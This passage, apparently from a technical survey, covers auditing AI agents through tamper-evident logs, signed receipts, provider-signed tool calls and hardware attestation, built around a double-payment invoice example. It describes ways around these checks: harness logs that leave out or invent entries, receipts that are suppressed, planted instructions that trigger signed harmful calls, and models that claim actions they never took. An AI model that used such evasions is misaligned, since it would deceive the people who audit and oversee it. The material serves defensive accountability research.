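Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. An auditor who holds the root and wants to check entry 2 asks the firm for that entry, *h*₁ and *right*. From these the auditor computes *h*₂, then *left*, then the root, and compares the result with the root on file. The auditor never sees entries 1 and 3. Even in a log of a million entries, the firm needs to supply only about 20 hashes with the entry being checked.

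The Flight Recorder closes a batch after a set number of entries, say 100, and links each batch to the one before. If *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*, the recorder publishes

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

If the firm later removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer fits.

The firm could send these values to one auditor and show the bank a different history, and each chain would be valid on its own. A public transparency log, which is a Merkle tree that anyone can read and that only ever grows, makes this harder. Browsers already use such logs to detect wrongly issued website certificates. If the firm publishes its roots there, the auditor and the bank can check that they have the same ones. In the Flight Recorder tests, only the version with published roots detected a forked history, and it did so at all ten positions.

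The auditor and the bank still have to trust the transparency log's operator or watch the log for misbehaviour. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead publish their roots on a public blockchain, so that companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed on an operator beforehand. They accept that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already agreed on one, and that internal audits need neither a log nor a blockchain. In a proposal submitted to the IETF, an independent party would hold the agent's records, not just their roots, and register them under SCITT, a general architecture for transparency logs.

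The cryptography itself takes little time or storage. The full Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to log an event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch. With batches of 100, the researchers estimate a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain layered on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, the company would have at most 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before its batch closed. The workloads were mostly synthetic, the real agent traces contained only 38 events, and the dollar figures depend on assumed prices.

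### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

These measures protect entries only after the harness has written them. The outside witness, which Zorz presents as the answer to missing records, can reveal only the loss of records that once existed. If the firm deletes Tuesday's entries and rebuilds the chain, a checkpoint from Tuesday evening will expose the deletion. But checkpoints can't reveal an entry the harness never wrote, because they will all still match the chain.

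A better log format can't reveal whether the harness failed to log an action. Suppose an agent makes two payments and the harness logs both. In a second case, the agent makes the same two payments plus a third, which the harness doesn't log. The two logs are identical, including their hashes, signatures, Merkle roots and checkpoints, so a reader with no other information will reach the same answer in both cases, whatever method they use. Either "complete" or "incomplete" would be wrong in one of the cases, so the reader can be sure of avoiding error only by answering that they can't tell.

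Zhao proves a lemma that no rule that reads only what the audited party wrote can establish that a log is complete. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because a harness that leaves an action out of the log can also avoid assigning it a number. A log can sometimes show that it is incomplete, for instance if it contains a result for a call that appears nowhere, but the absence of such clues doesn't show that it is complete.

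Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. The researchers then asked two language models whether the records were faithful. Neither could tell the records with omissions from honest ones. One flagged 7 of the 14 records with omissions as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. The other flagged 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 honest records.

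A second record, kept outside the harness, exposed all 28. It covered the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes started and the files changed. Entries missing from the harness log were omissions, and entries that appeared only in that log were fabrications or rewrites. In another 84 runs, with comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms.

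The provider can be that second writer for model traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from those 84 runs, and every one matched the outside record exactly. If an integrator drops a tool call from its log, the provider's copy could therefore reveal the omission. But the provider's copy contains only what reached the model. In another experiment, the researchers changed failing test results to passing ones before the model or the log received them. The record of model traffic then contained the same false result, and only the test program's exit code, logged outside the harness, showed that the test had failed. The provider's copy would also not show the invoice agent's second payment, because the model received only the word "paid".

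### Emails without approval

An auditor cannot verify a log from the log alone, and which other records they need depends on the claim being checked. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when four things are fixed beforehand: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

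An auditor can give one of three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish even one violation. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao argues that agents make three conditions for support harder to meet:

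- **Coverage.** The evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation, for example through a gateway log that the agent's team doesn't write.
- **Authorization.** If the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must show that the person approved this action with these arguments.
- **Completeness apart from integrity.** Valid signatures and hashes on the agent's own log don't count as evidence that nothing is missing.

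Each of Zhao's proofs shows that, without the necessary evidence, the same records would also fit a second history in which the claim is false. The conditions are necessary but may not be enough. A gateway log is little use if the agent can reach outside systems without going through the gateway.

Zhao's worked example is a firm that says "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the firm's agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each email was sent, a signed-in person must have approved a grant specifying the recipient and the attachment's hash. The evidence is the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

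| Email | Evidence | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tx-19 | A user approved a grant, and four seconds later the gateway delivered an email with the same recipient and attachment | Meets the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent logged a user's confirmation in its chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
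| A fourth email | The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains three, and the server has no grant for the extra one | Undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March. The user may well have wanted to send it, but the policy doesn't accept a click recorded by the agent's own interface as approval. Without tx-23, the auditor still couldn't determine whether the claim was true. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in a complete gateway log to a grant.

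The case is invented, and Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real agent. The method also treats the gateway and the authorization server as independent because other teams at the firm run them. An outside auditor who distrusts the whole firm would want a record from another company, such as the bank's statement in the invoice case.

### Recording each call and recovering lost logs

The earlier *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, covers what an auditor needs to judge a single action. It sets out five dimensions:

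- **Action recoverability:** whether the records show what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** whether they include the context, such as retries and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** whether someone can determine from them if the action followed the rules.
- **Responsibility attribution:** whether they identify the people and components behind the action.
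- **Evidence integrity:** how well the records are protected, from no protection through append-only storage and hash chains to signatures.

The top grade for integrity is lenient, because the company running the agent may hold the signing key itself. An outside checkpoint would give stronger protection against tampering, but the scale has no grade for it.

Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. The first is a scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The researchers argue that software with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure the logs, so its findings can't be counted as gaps in logging.

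Aegis is software that sits between the model's tool call and its execution. It checks each call against a policy, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry in every case. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, presumably mostly for the checks and the network round trip, since the Flight Recorder needs little time for hashing. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records which component made a call but only part of the chain of agents and people behind the call, and it can't record calls that bypass Aegis.

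The third set of experiments tests what an auditor can recover when the logs are missing. The method hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the model generates it. An auditor with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a joint document. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. With all agent identifiers removed, accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The method requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and it works only on text that survives. It might show which agent drafted an email to a supplier, but not which agent made a bank transfer.

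All three tools come from the same group of researchers, who haven't yet carried out a full audit of a deployed system.

### Getting the log to an auditor

Auditors may be unable to get an agent's logs, and logs kept on only one machine can disappear. Kuan told Zorz that an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and took about 17,600 actions over five days, and that investigators could retrieve only some of its logs.

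Exporting a log is the simplest way to hand it over. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a single archive file that contains a session's hash-chained log, a signature and a small program that checks both. A cautious auditor would use a separate copy of the program, because the company under audit supplies the archive. The company also chooses which sessions to export, so the auditor needs earlier checkpoints or another party's records to detect missing sessions.

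A proposal submitted to the IETF gives a registered auditor permanent read-only access to audit records, along with alerts, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for an export. The auditor can check the records before anyone knows of a problem, when the firm has less reason to hide anything. However, this also lets an outsider routinely read records that may contain customers' data.

The Flight Recorder encrypts the content of each entry with its own key, so the firm can give an auditor access to specific entries on request without exposing the rest. If an auditor wants to examine three events out of a thousand, the firm hands over three keys, and the auditor can check the decrypted entries against the published root. If the firm refuses to provide the keys or has lost the encrypted files, the auditor still has proof that the entries existed but cannot read them. If a court orders the firm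 to surrender the key for a whole batch, every entry in that batch becomes readable.

A provider could receive logs in any of these ways, and it needs less log data than an auditor because it already has the model traffic. The tool server's two entries would be enough for the invoice if they included the session identifier and the tool call ID.

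## Signed receipts for tool calls

A receipt is a signed statement by one party that it carried out or received a particular tool call. Anyone with the right key can check it without contacting the signer. Receipts would create evidence while the agent works, whereas an auditor who compares the integrator's log with a bank statement needs the bank's help and usually asks for it only after something has gone wrong. But a receipt's value depends largely on who holds the signing key, because the holder can also sign a false receipt.

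Suppose again that the invoice firm's payment code runs in a tool server, which sent the same order to the bank twice and returned "paid" to the harness once. The receipts would depend on the signer:

| Who signs | Whom the receipt protects against | Who can still sign a false one | Receipts for the double payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The harness | The model | The integrator | One for the tool call |
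| A proxy between the harness and the tool server | The model, or an attacker inside the harness | The integrator | One for the tool call |
| The harness and the tool server | Either signer acting alone | Both together, or one company that runs both | One with two signatures |
| The bank | The model and the integrator | The bank | Two, one for each order |

### Receipts from the harness

A model may tell its user that it did something it never did. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses receipts to catch this. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the harness signs the receipts and the model never sees the key. If the invoice agent searches for a supplier's open invoices, the process runs as follows:

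1. The model requests the search and the harness runs it.
2. The harness creates a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, a few extracted facts such as amounts, the time, the duration and a signature.
3. The harness gives the model the search output and the receipt's ID.
4. The model writes its answer and tags each factual claim with the ID of the receipt behind it.
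5. Separate software looks up each ID and compares the claim with the receipt.

If the model never made the search, it has no receipt to cite, and an invented ID won't match any receipt on file. If it reports five open invoices when the search returned three, the count won't match the receipt. The method depends partly on the model adding tags in step 4, which Claude did in about 92% of replies and open-weight models did in 85%. NabaOS treats an untagged reply as unsupported, but it can still catch some errors in the reply, such as a wrong count.

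Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted agent replies in four languages, 1,200 of them with a planted error. It detected 94.2% of references to calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing. It did worst on invented web sources, at 78.4%, because checking those means fetching pages that may be unavailable. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies and added about 12 milliseconds to each reply. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which seems inconsistent with the 87% average across the six types of error, since each type appears equally often in the test. Basu also acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

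The signature also leaves part of the receipt unprotected. Basu says that changing the count in a receipt would invalidate the signature, but the published formula covers only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. Someone could therefore edit the count or the extracted facts in a stored receipt without invalidating the signature. A checker would need the original output, which the signed hash does protect, to detect the change.

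NabaOS receipts can't expose a dishonest integrator, because the integrator's harness holds the signing key. The signature is an HMAC, a code that the same secret key both creates and checks. A provider or auditor would need that key to check a receipt, and could then forge receipts too. An ordinary digital signature would let them check receipts without being able to forge them, but the harness could still sign a receipt for a payment that never happened. Even if the integrator is honest, the receipts would miss the second payment to the supplier, because NabaOS creates exactly one per tool call. Basu designed the system to protect users from a model's mistakes, and it's reasonable to trust the harness for that purpose.

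### Receipts from a proxy

If an attacker takes over the harness, a key stored inside it is no longer safe. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the key into a proxy, a separate program that passes messages between the agent and its tool servers. The proxy signs a receipt for each call and distinguishes four outcomes: the tool finished, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed partway through. The difference between the last two matters for payments because a crashed server may already have sent the order. In 40 test calls, ten for each outcome, the proxy classified every one correctly.

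Maxwell's software then checks the agent's message to the user against the receipts. On 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 messages with unsupported claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 honest ones. In seven of these false alarms, the agent had honestly reported that it tried something and failed.

The proxy signs only for calls that pass through it, so an agent that can also run shell commands can act without a receipt. It also signs whatever the tool server returns, and Maxwell concedes that if the server falsely reports success, the false receipt will still have a valid signature. The invoice firm's tool server returned "paid", so the proxy would have signed a receipt for one successful payment, while a proxy between the tool server and the bank would have signed receipts for two.

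Some proxies sign access decisions instead of tool results. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a receipt for the outcome of a policy check, such as "allow" or "deny". An "allow" receipt doesn't show that the tool ran or succeeded. Farley requires a second receipt after the call to show that, and warns that its absence doesn't prove the proxy blocked the action. The draft also bans raw tool arguments from receipts to protect privacy. A decision receipt for the invoice payment would therefore contain the tool's name and perhaps a hash of the policy, but not the supplier's account number.

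Farley's draft also forbids checkers from relying on a public key included in the receipt. Otherwise, a forger could change the receipt, sign it with a new key and include the matching public key, and the check would succeed. Checkers must get the key elsewhere, such as from the signer's website. Farley added this rule after a public test of an earlier draft exposed the problem.

Figuera (2026) surveyed other receipt systems in *Notarized Agents* and found that three more proxy designs, Pipelock, AgentROA and Attested Intelligence, also sign receipts on machines the integrator controls. Pipelock's developers list signing by an independent third party as a future feature. That would prevent an integrator from forging a receipt by itself, but the integrator could still make calls that bypass the proxy.

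Two designs from autumn 2026 include more in the evidence but still rely on the integrator. *CATP* (2026) ties each signed permission to an entry in the local log and supplies the day's log up to that entry. An auditor can check the full action and its place in the log, but gets no evidence about later entries or about logs the integrator withholds.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) links each claim in an agent's answer to the source passage behind it, the version of that source and the steps that led to the claim. Checks on these links detected 1,275 of 1,280 cases in which a valid citation from one run was attached to a claim from another. However, Hu and colleagues assume that the harness and its logger are trustworthy, so if the tool server falsely reported "paid", that report would pass as a genuine source.

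### Two signatures on one receipt

A second signature helps if the two signers have different interests. In Signet, an open-source project, the agent signs its request and the tool server signs its response with its own key. If the bank ran that server, the server's signature would be evidence against a dishonest integrator. But a copy of Signet's documentation on Glama recommends that both ends sign "when you control both sides", so one company would hold both keys.

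In his comparison table, Figuera marks Signet as lacking signatures from the receiving service. This seems too harsh, since he describes the server as signing with its own key. Whether those signatures are independent depends on who runs the server.

xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, takes a different pair of signers. The agent that made the call signs, and so can the party that delegated the task, such as a coordinating agent at another company. The tool or service doesn't have to take part, which makes the format easier to adopt. Before signing, the delegating party should at least confirm that it issued the task and that the hash of the input matches. If it signs whatever it receives, its signature shows only that it accepted the receipt.

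The draft acknowledges that the delegating party may not have seen the result, so its signature doesn't confirm that the call succeeded. It also acknowledges that two signers can collude or belong to the same operator. Because the agent makes one receipt for the tool call, the invoice firm's second payment would again be missing.

### Sello, from token to receipt

In the invoice example, only the bank saw both orders arrive and executed them. A few protocols therefore have the service do the signing. In x402, a web payment protocol, the server can sign an offer when it asks for payment and a receipt when it delivers, according to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*. The server sends both to the client that made the request, so an integrator that runs the client could discard a receipt it dislikes.

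Figuera's protocol, Sello, avoids this by publishing the receipts in encrypted form. It is meant for an owner, the person or company an agent acts for, who doesn't trust whoever runs the agent. Suppose the invoice firm now rents its agent from a software company. The firm is the owner and the software company is the integrator. Sello uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. One payment works as follows:

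1. **Token.** The firm creates a key pair. The server that issues the agent's authorization token puts the firm's public key in the token and signs it. The token can also list the transparency logs (public, append-only logs) where receipts should go.
2. **Call.** The agent sends the bank a payment order together with the token. The bank checks the token's signature.
3. **Action.** The bank executes the order or refuses it.
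4. **Receipt.** The bank records the type of action, hashes of the order and of its reply, the outcome, the time and an identifier for the agent. It can add fields of its own.
5. **Encryption and signature.** The bank encrypts this record with the firm's public key and signs the result with the bank's own key. A short header remains unencrypted. It contains a hash of the token, the ID of the bank's key and the address of the log.
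6. **Publication.** The bank sends the receipt to the log, which returns a proof that it has stored the entry.
7. **Retrieval.** The firm hashes its copy of the token and asks the log for all receipts with that hash. For each one it checks the log's proof, looks up the bank's public key in a registry, checks the bank's signature and decrypts the record.

The integrator can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the bank's key. It also can't redirect receipts to itself by putting its own public key in the token, since the bank would see that the issuer's signature no longer matched. This protection fails if the integrator also controls the server that issues tokens.

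A thief who steals the bank's signing key could put any date on a receipt. When the bank reports the theft, Sello therefore goes by when the log stored each receipt. It rejects receipts logged after the reported time, including backdated forgeries, and keeps those logged earlier.

The firm doesn't see the amount unless the bank adds it as an extra field. The firm can use hashes to confirm that a receipt belongs to a particular order, but only if it has an exact copy of that order. The integrator's software wrote the order, so the firm may have to ask the integrator for a copy.

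Creating and checking a receipt takes little computing. On one Apple laptop, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to verify it. Each receipt is 467 bytes, however large the action, because it stores the order and reply only as hashes. Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds, and that a service handling 1,000 calls a second would spend 0.45 seconds of processor time per second on receipts. These figures exclude network time because the test used a simulated log inside the same program. A real bank could keep the network from delaying a payment by confirming the payment first and submitting the receipt in the background.

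No service had adopted Sello when Figuera's paper appeared.

### Two orders from one tool call

If the bank used Sello, it would sign one receipt at 10:02:07 and another at 10:02:41. The firm would find both under the same token hash and see, without relying on the integrator's log, that the bank had executed two payment orders with identical content.

A duplicate payment made within the same second might escape notice. Sello tells owners to count receipts as one event if they share the same signing key, token hash, action type, input hash, output hash and time to the second. Figuera included this rule because a service could encrypt and sign an old event again, and the new copy would look different from the first. The two payments here are 34 seconds apart, so the firm counts both. But if the network had delivered one order twice within the same second, and the bank had replied "paid" each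 time, all six values would match and the firm would count only one of the two payments. The bank can prevent this by putting a unique transaction number in each reply, which changes the output hash.

The rule also does little against a dishonest bank. If the bank signs an old payment again with a new time, the firm will count a payment that never happened. xkumakichi's format has a related weakness. Its receipts have no unique numbers, so two calls with the same content, duration and completion time to the millisecond produce identical receipts.

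The bank's receipts also don't show which tool call led to each order. If the agent gets a new token for every run, the token hash identifies the session, but a token that lasts for months covers many runs. The bank could copy the session identifier and the tool call number into its optional fields if the harness sends them.

### Actions and receipts that go missing

No outside party signs a receipt when an agent deletes files on the integrator's own server or pays through a bank that doesn't use Sello. Figuera calls the general problem the suppression attack. An owner who finds no receipts can't tell whether the agent did nothing or took actions that nobody signed.

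Figuera's proposed remedy is a heartbeat. The token would name a few services that must issue a receipt every so many seconds during a session, whether or not the agent calls them. A gap would suggest that someone was blocking receipts. The integrator might block the heartbeats too, so he suggests sending some straight to the owner. He hasn't built this, and it would address only part of the problem, because the heartbeats from the named services would continue as usual if the agent paid through another bank.

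Receipts can also exist without reaching the owner. A log that holds twenty matching receipts could return ten, and each of the ten would pass every check. The operator may do this on purpose, or its search index may be incomplete. Sigstore Rekor, the existing public log that Sello uses as its reference, may not be able to search by token hash without extra software. Figuera offers three remedies:

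- The log signs a statement that its answer includes every match up to a certain point.
- The owner downloads the whole log and searches it. This is expensive, but the operator can no longer leave out matches.
- Services send each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner asks all of them.

These remedies work only for receipts that the service submitted. Sello's Python package can submit receipts in the background, so a receipt could be lost if the bank's program crashed after the payment but before the submission. The owner could look for such losses by comparing receipts with the agent's own log. Figuera argues that if the log contains a call without a matching receipt, either the agent is lying or the service is colluding with the integrator, but a crash could also leave a call without a receipt.

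Another approach is to commit in advance to which receipts should exist. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) does this for tests of AI agents. The testers sign a list of every planned run before the first one starts, so dropping the runs that went badly would leave a visible gap. The invoice firm could likewise publish a hash of each day's invoice list every morning. An auditor could then ask about any listed invoice that had no receipt. But the list wouldn't help with an unlisted payment that left no receipt, and *ClaimReceipt* concedes that no receipt system can detect transactions kept from the witness.

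The protection that receipts offer also depends on the rules of the software that checks them. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes a setup in which the receiving company's gateway signs a receipt for each message it admits. The paper reports 1,600 checks on records with a missing or altered part. The software accepted 100 of them, all with a missing receipt and all under a setting that made receipts optional. Under that setting, an attacker can delete a receipt instead of forging one.

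Under Zhao's conditions for auditing logs, a bank's receipt for an unapproved payment could contradict a claim that a person approved every payment, but receipts for approved payments alone couldn't support that claim.

### False receipts and true receipts for harmful actions

A bank that colludes with the integrator can sign a receipt for a payment that never took place, and the receipt will pass every check. Figuera proposes collecting receipts from more services. A real payment also reaches the supplier's bank, so if that bank signs receipts too, a payment with only one receipt looks suspicious. Figuera presents this as an extra layer of defence, not a guarantee. It works only if several independent services observe the same action and the owner can obtain all their receipts. In Sello, the supplier's bank would never see the agent's token, so it wouldn't know whose key to use for encryption,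 and the owner would have to get its confirmation some other way.

A receipt can also be accurate when the action it records is harmful. Suppose a fraudster emails the firm a fake invoice and the agent pays it. The bank executed a valid order, so it signs a truthful receipt with the outcome "success". The receipt helps the firm trace the money but contains no sign that the invoice was fake.

Farley's draft has an optional field that could help in such cases. It holds evidence for the decision, such as another organisation's statement that a condition was met. Before approving a payment, the firm's proxy might require a signed confirmation from the supplier that the invoice was genuine. The checker may count this as independent only if the supplier signed it with its own key and the checker got that key from outside the receipt. If the proxy only names the supplier as its source, the evidence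 is no better than the proxy's own claim. Requiring the supplier's confirmation could catch a fake invoice, but not a genuine one that the agent should have disputed.

### Letting a provider or auditor read the receipts

In Sello, only the owner can read a receipt. The invoice firm could learn of the second payment, but the model's provider and an outside auditor could not. If the firm had built the agent itself, it would be both the owner and the integrator. The bank's receipts would still protect the firm from a faulty or hijacked agent, but an auditor investigating the firm would depend on it to open them.

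The auditor needs a key that opens the original encrypted receipt. The bank signed that version, so if the firm sent a decrypted copy, the auditor couldn't tell whether the text matched what the bank signed. If the firm hands over its private key, the auditor can read every receipt that anyone has encrypted with the matching public key. Sello's documentation mentions a separate viewer key that the owner can delegate, but the owner decides whether to do so.

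To remove that choice, Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for two readers, the owner and a regulator. The regulator would publish its public key in an official registry and could read receipts during an audit without the owner's cooperation. The same method could work for a provider, with several changes:

- **A second key.** The token would have to contain the provider's public key as well as the owner's, and the bank's software would have to encrypt for both. The current version encrypts only for the owner.
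- **A way to find the receipts.** The provider would need the token's hash to search the log. The harness could send this hash with each model request, perhaps as the session identifier. The hash doesn't let anyone use the token.
- **A link to the tool call.** The bank would have to include the number of the tool call so that the provider could match each receipt to a proposal.
- **Readable details.** The provider has the arguments that the model wrote, whereas the bank hashes the order that the payment code built from them. The two differ in format, so their hashes differ even when the payment is correct. The provider would need the amount and payee in readable form.

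The second of these changes would be useful even without the others. The token hash and the ID of the bank's key are not encrypted, so a provider with the token hash could count the bank's receipts without reading them. If it had seen one proposed payment and found two receipts, it could ask the firm about the difference. The extra receipt might be harmless, because checking an account balance also produces one, and the provider can't tell them apart while the type of action is encrypted. Anyone else who obtained the hash could count the receipts too.

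## Signed tool calls, attested software and proofs of a result's origin

A bank's receipt can show that a payment happened, but the bank can't tell from a payment order whether the model proposed that amount or the integrator's software changed it. Three techniques could connect the proposal, the execution and the result without having to trust the integrator. The provider can sign the tool call, the integrator can run its software on hardware that signs a statement of which program it loaded, and a cryptographic proof can show that a result came from the bank's website or from a particular calculation.

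### A tool call the bank can check

Suppose the provider signed every tool call with its private key. The invoice payment would then go like this:

1. The model proposes paying the supplier 4,800 euros. The provider's server signs the tool's name, the arguments, the call's ID and an expiry time, and returns the signature with the call.
2. The harness passes both to the tool server, which builds the payment order and attaches them.
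3. The bank looks up the provider's public key, checks the signature, and compares the signed payee and amount with those in the order.

If the tool server changed 4,800 euros to 48,000, the bank would notice. It would also notice if the harness lowered the amount to stay within the firm's payment cap, so it would need a rule for harmless changes. The signature would not cover values that the integrator's code fills in, such as an order number the model never receives.

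The meaning of the arguments also depends on the tool's description. An amount of 4800 means euros under one description and cents under another, and the integrator can change the description after the model has read it. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) addresses this with a gateway that signs a credential for each tool, covering its name, a hash of its description and an expiry time. The harness attaches the credential for the description the model saw, even if the description has since changed. The provider does not sign this credential, but it could include the same hash in its own signature.

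A valid signature would prove that the provider's model produced this call, but not that the model had a good reason to, because the integrator writes the prompt and can tell the model to request a payment of 50,000 euros. The provider would at least have that request in its records. If the bank refused unsigned orders from agents, the integrator could send an order the provider had never seen only by disguising it as a clerk's.

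An attacker can also get a call signed by planting instructions in something the agent reads. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes AttestMCP, a scheme in which the agent's client software signs each call and the receiving end checks both the signature and whether a table permits the tool and arguments. The signature is valid whether the user wanted the call or an attacker induced it, so only the table limits the damage. A harmful call still passes both checks if it uses a permitted tool with permitted arguments.

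### What providers sign today

No major provider offers signatures that a bank could use in this way. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to govern AI models in use, drawing on four vendors' documentation from May 2026. Of these vendors, Anthropic signs the model's reasoning blocks, the intermediate text a model writes before it answers or calls a tool. Google's signatures apply to both reasoning and function calls, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if it lacks a required signature. OpenAI checks that a call's arguments fit the tool's schema but doesn't sign the call, and Amazon's Bedrock keeps an audit log without signing individual calls.

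These signatures let the provider recognise its own output and reject an altered copy. Without them, the harness could rewrite the model's earlier reasoning, because it sends the whole conversation back with every request. But the provider creates the signature before the tool runs, so it can't contain information about the tool's effect. The harness then writes the tool result without such a signature, so it could return "paid" without contacting the bank, and the signature on the reasoning would still be valid.

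Ansari rates tool-call signing as deployable because two vendors already use the underlying technology in production. A second rater, who checked a sample of the ratings, rated it one step lower. Ansari expects other vendors could adopt the existing kind of signing within 6 to 12 months if a regulator required it. Signatures that outsiders can verify would need further specification.

### A one-time number for each payment

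In the double payment, the tool server sent the bank the same order twice. If it had attached the provider's signed call each time, the bank would still have paid twice, because both copies would have had a valid signature and the right amount.

To stop the second payment, the provider must include a one-time number in what it signs, and the bank must remember which numbers it has already accepted. When the second order arrives, the bank recognizes the number and returns the first result instead of paying again. The integrator's software can't replace this number when it retries, although it can replace an idempotency key. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tests checks placed between a model and its tools. Its attacks include this kind of replay, in which a record has a valid signature but its one-time number has already been used.

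The bank must store the number and execute the payment as one indivisible step, or two copies of the call that arrive together could both pass. It must keep each number at least until the signature expires. The signature should also name the bank, because otherwise a second bank, with no record of the number, would accept the same call. If one tool call pays forty suppliers, each payment needs its own number, or the bank will block all but the first.

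The number doesn't prevent a duplicate payment if the model itself tries again. If the tool server accurately reports the timeout and the model proposes the payment again, the provider signs a new call with a new number, and the bank pays both. To catch the duplicate, someone would have to compare the invoice numbers.

### Running the tool server on attested hardware

Signed calls give the provider no evidence of what the integrator's software did, but remote attestation can supply some. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's own software. Intel, AMD and others build TEEs into server processors. The IETF published a general architecture for remote attestation in 2023 and a standard token format in 2025. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent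 evidence* (2026) combines the IETF architecture with packages of evidence about an agent's actions.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used attestation to prove that an agent's replies had gone through a particular safety filter. The invoice firm could run its tool server the same way:

1. **Reference.** The firm gives the auditor the tool server's code. The auditor builds the program and computes its hash, the expected measurement.
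2. **Measurement.** When the program loads into the TEE, the hardware computes the same kind of hash, *m*.
3. **Commitment.** After a tool call, the program hashes the call *x* together with its result *r*: *d* = H(*x* ‖ *r*).
4. **Signed statement.** The hardware signs *m* and *d* with a protected key. Certificates link this key to the chip's manufacturer or, on Amazon's version, to Amazon.
5. **Check.** The auditor verifies the signature and certificates, compares *m* with the expected measurement, and recomputes *d* from the call and the result.

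In simulated attacks, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100, and the agent's reply in another 100. The check detected the tampering in all 210 trials.

A harness can run this way too, and the integrator doesn't have to reveal its prompts. In Jin and colleagues' design, a public outer program later loads the private agent as a secret input and controls its inputs and outputs. The agent must not be able to run its own commands inside the TEE, or it could bypass the outer program without changing the measurement. A measurement describes the program at launch, so it won't show whether an attacker has taken over the running program through a bug.

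A program may leave an action out of its log, a problem that signing the log can't solve but attestation partly can. Suppose the auditor has read the tool server's code and knows that before every order, the server sends an entry to an outside log and waits for confirmation. A valid attestation is then good evidence that the log contains every order this server sent. But the firm must not have another program that can pay from the same account. The bank can ensure this by releasing the payment credentials only to a machine with the right measurement.

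None of this would have prevented the double payment. The faulty retry code is part of the program that the hardware measures, so the attestation would be valid and the server would still pay twice. The auditor would find both orders in the log, and might have found the bug earlier by reading the code.

The filter in Jin and colleagues' tests had similar limits. The genuine filter ran, but it caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and an integrator with the public code can practise getting around it. They warn against advertising their proof as one of safety. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job, rather than only which code is running. A limit of one payment per invoice could catch the retry, if AEGIS could observe the outgoing orders and someone had thought to set that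 limit.

### What attestation costs

Jin and colleagues ran an agent based on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, in an Amazon TEE. Replies and safety checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine, and each signed statement took about 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. A firm that pays forty suppliers a day would hardly notice the delay. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, about 19 cents instead of 1 cent, mainly because the TEE has to keep all its software in memory. That adds roughly $130 a month for an agent that runs continuously.

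Attestation takes longer in other systems because it covers more. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured 8.3 seconds to attest its platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent, plus about 200 milliseconds for a user's input and output. A system can save and reuse most of these attestation reports. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a complete attestation of the processor and the graphics chip took about 1.2 seconds.

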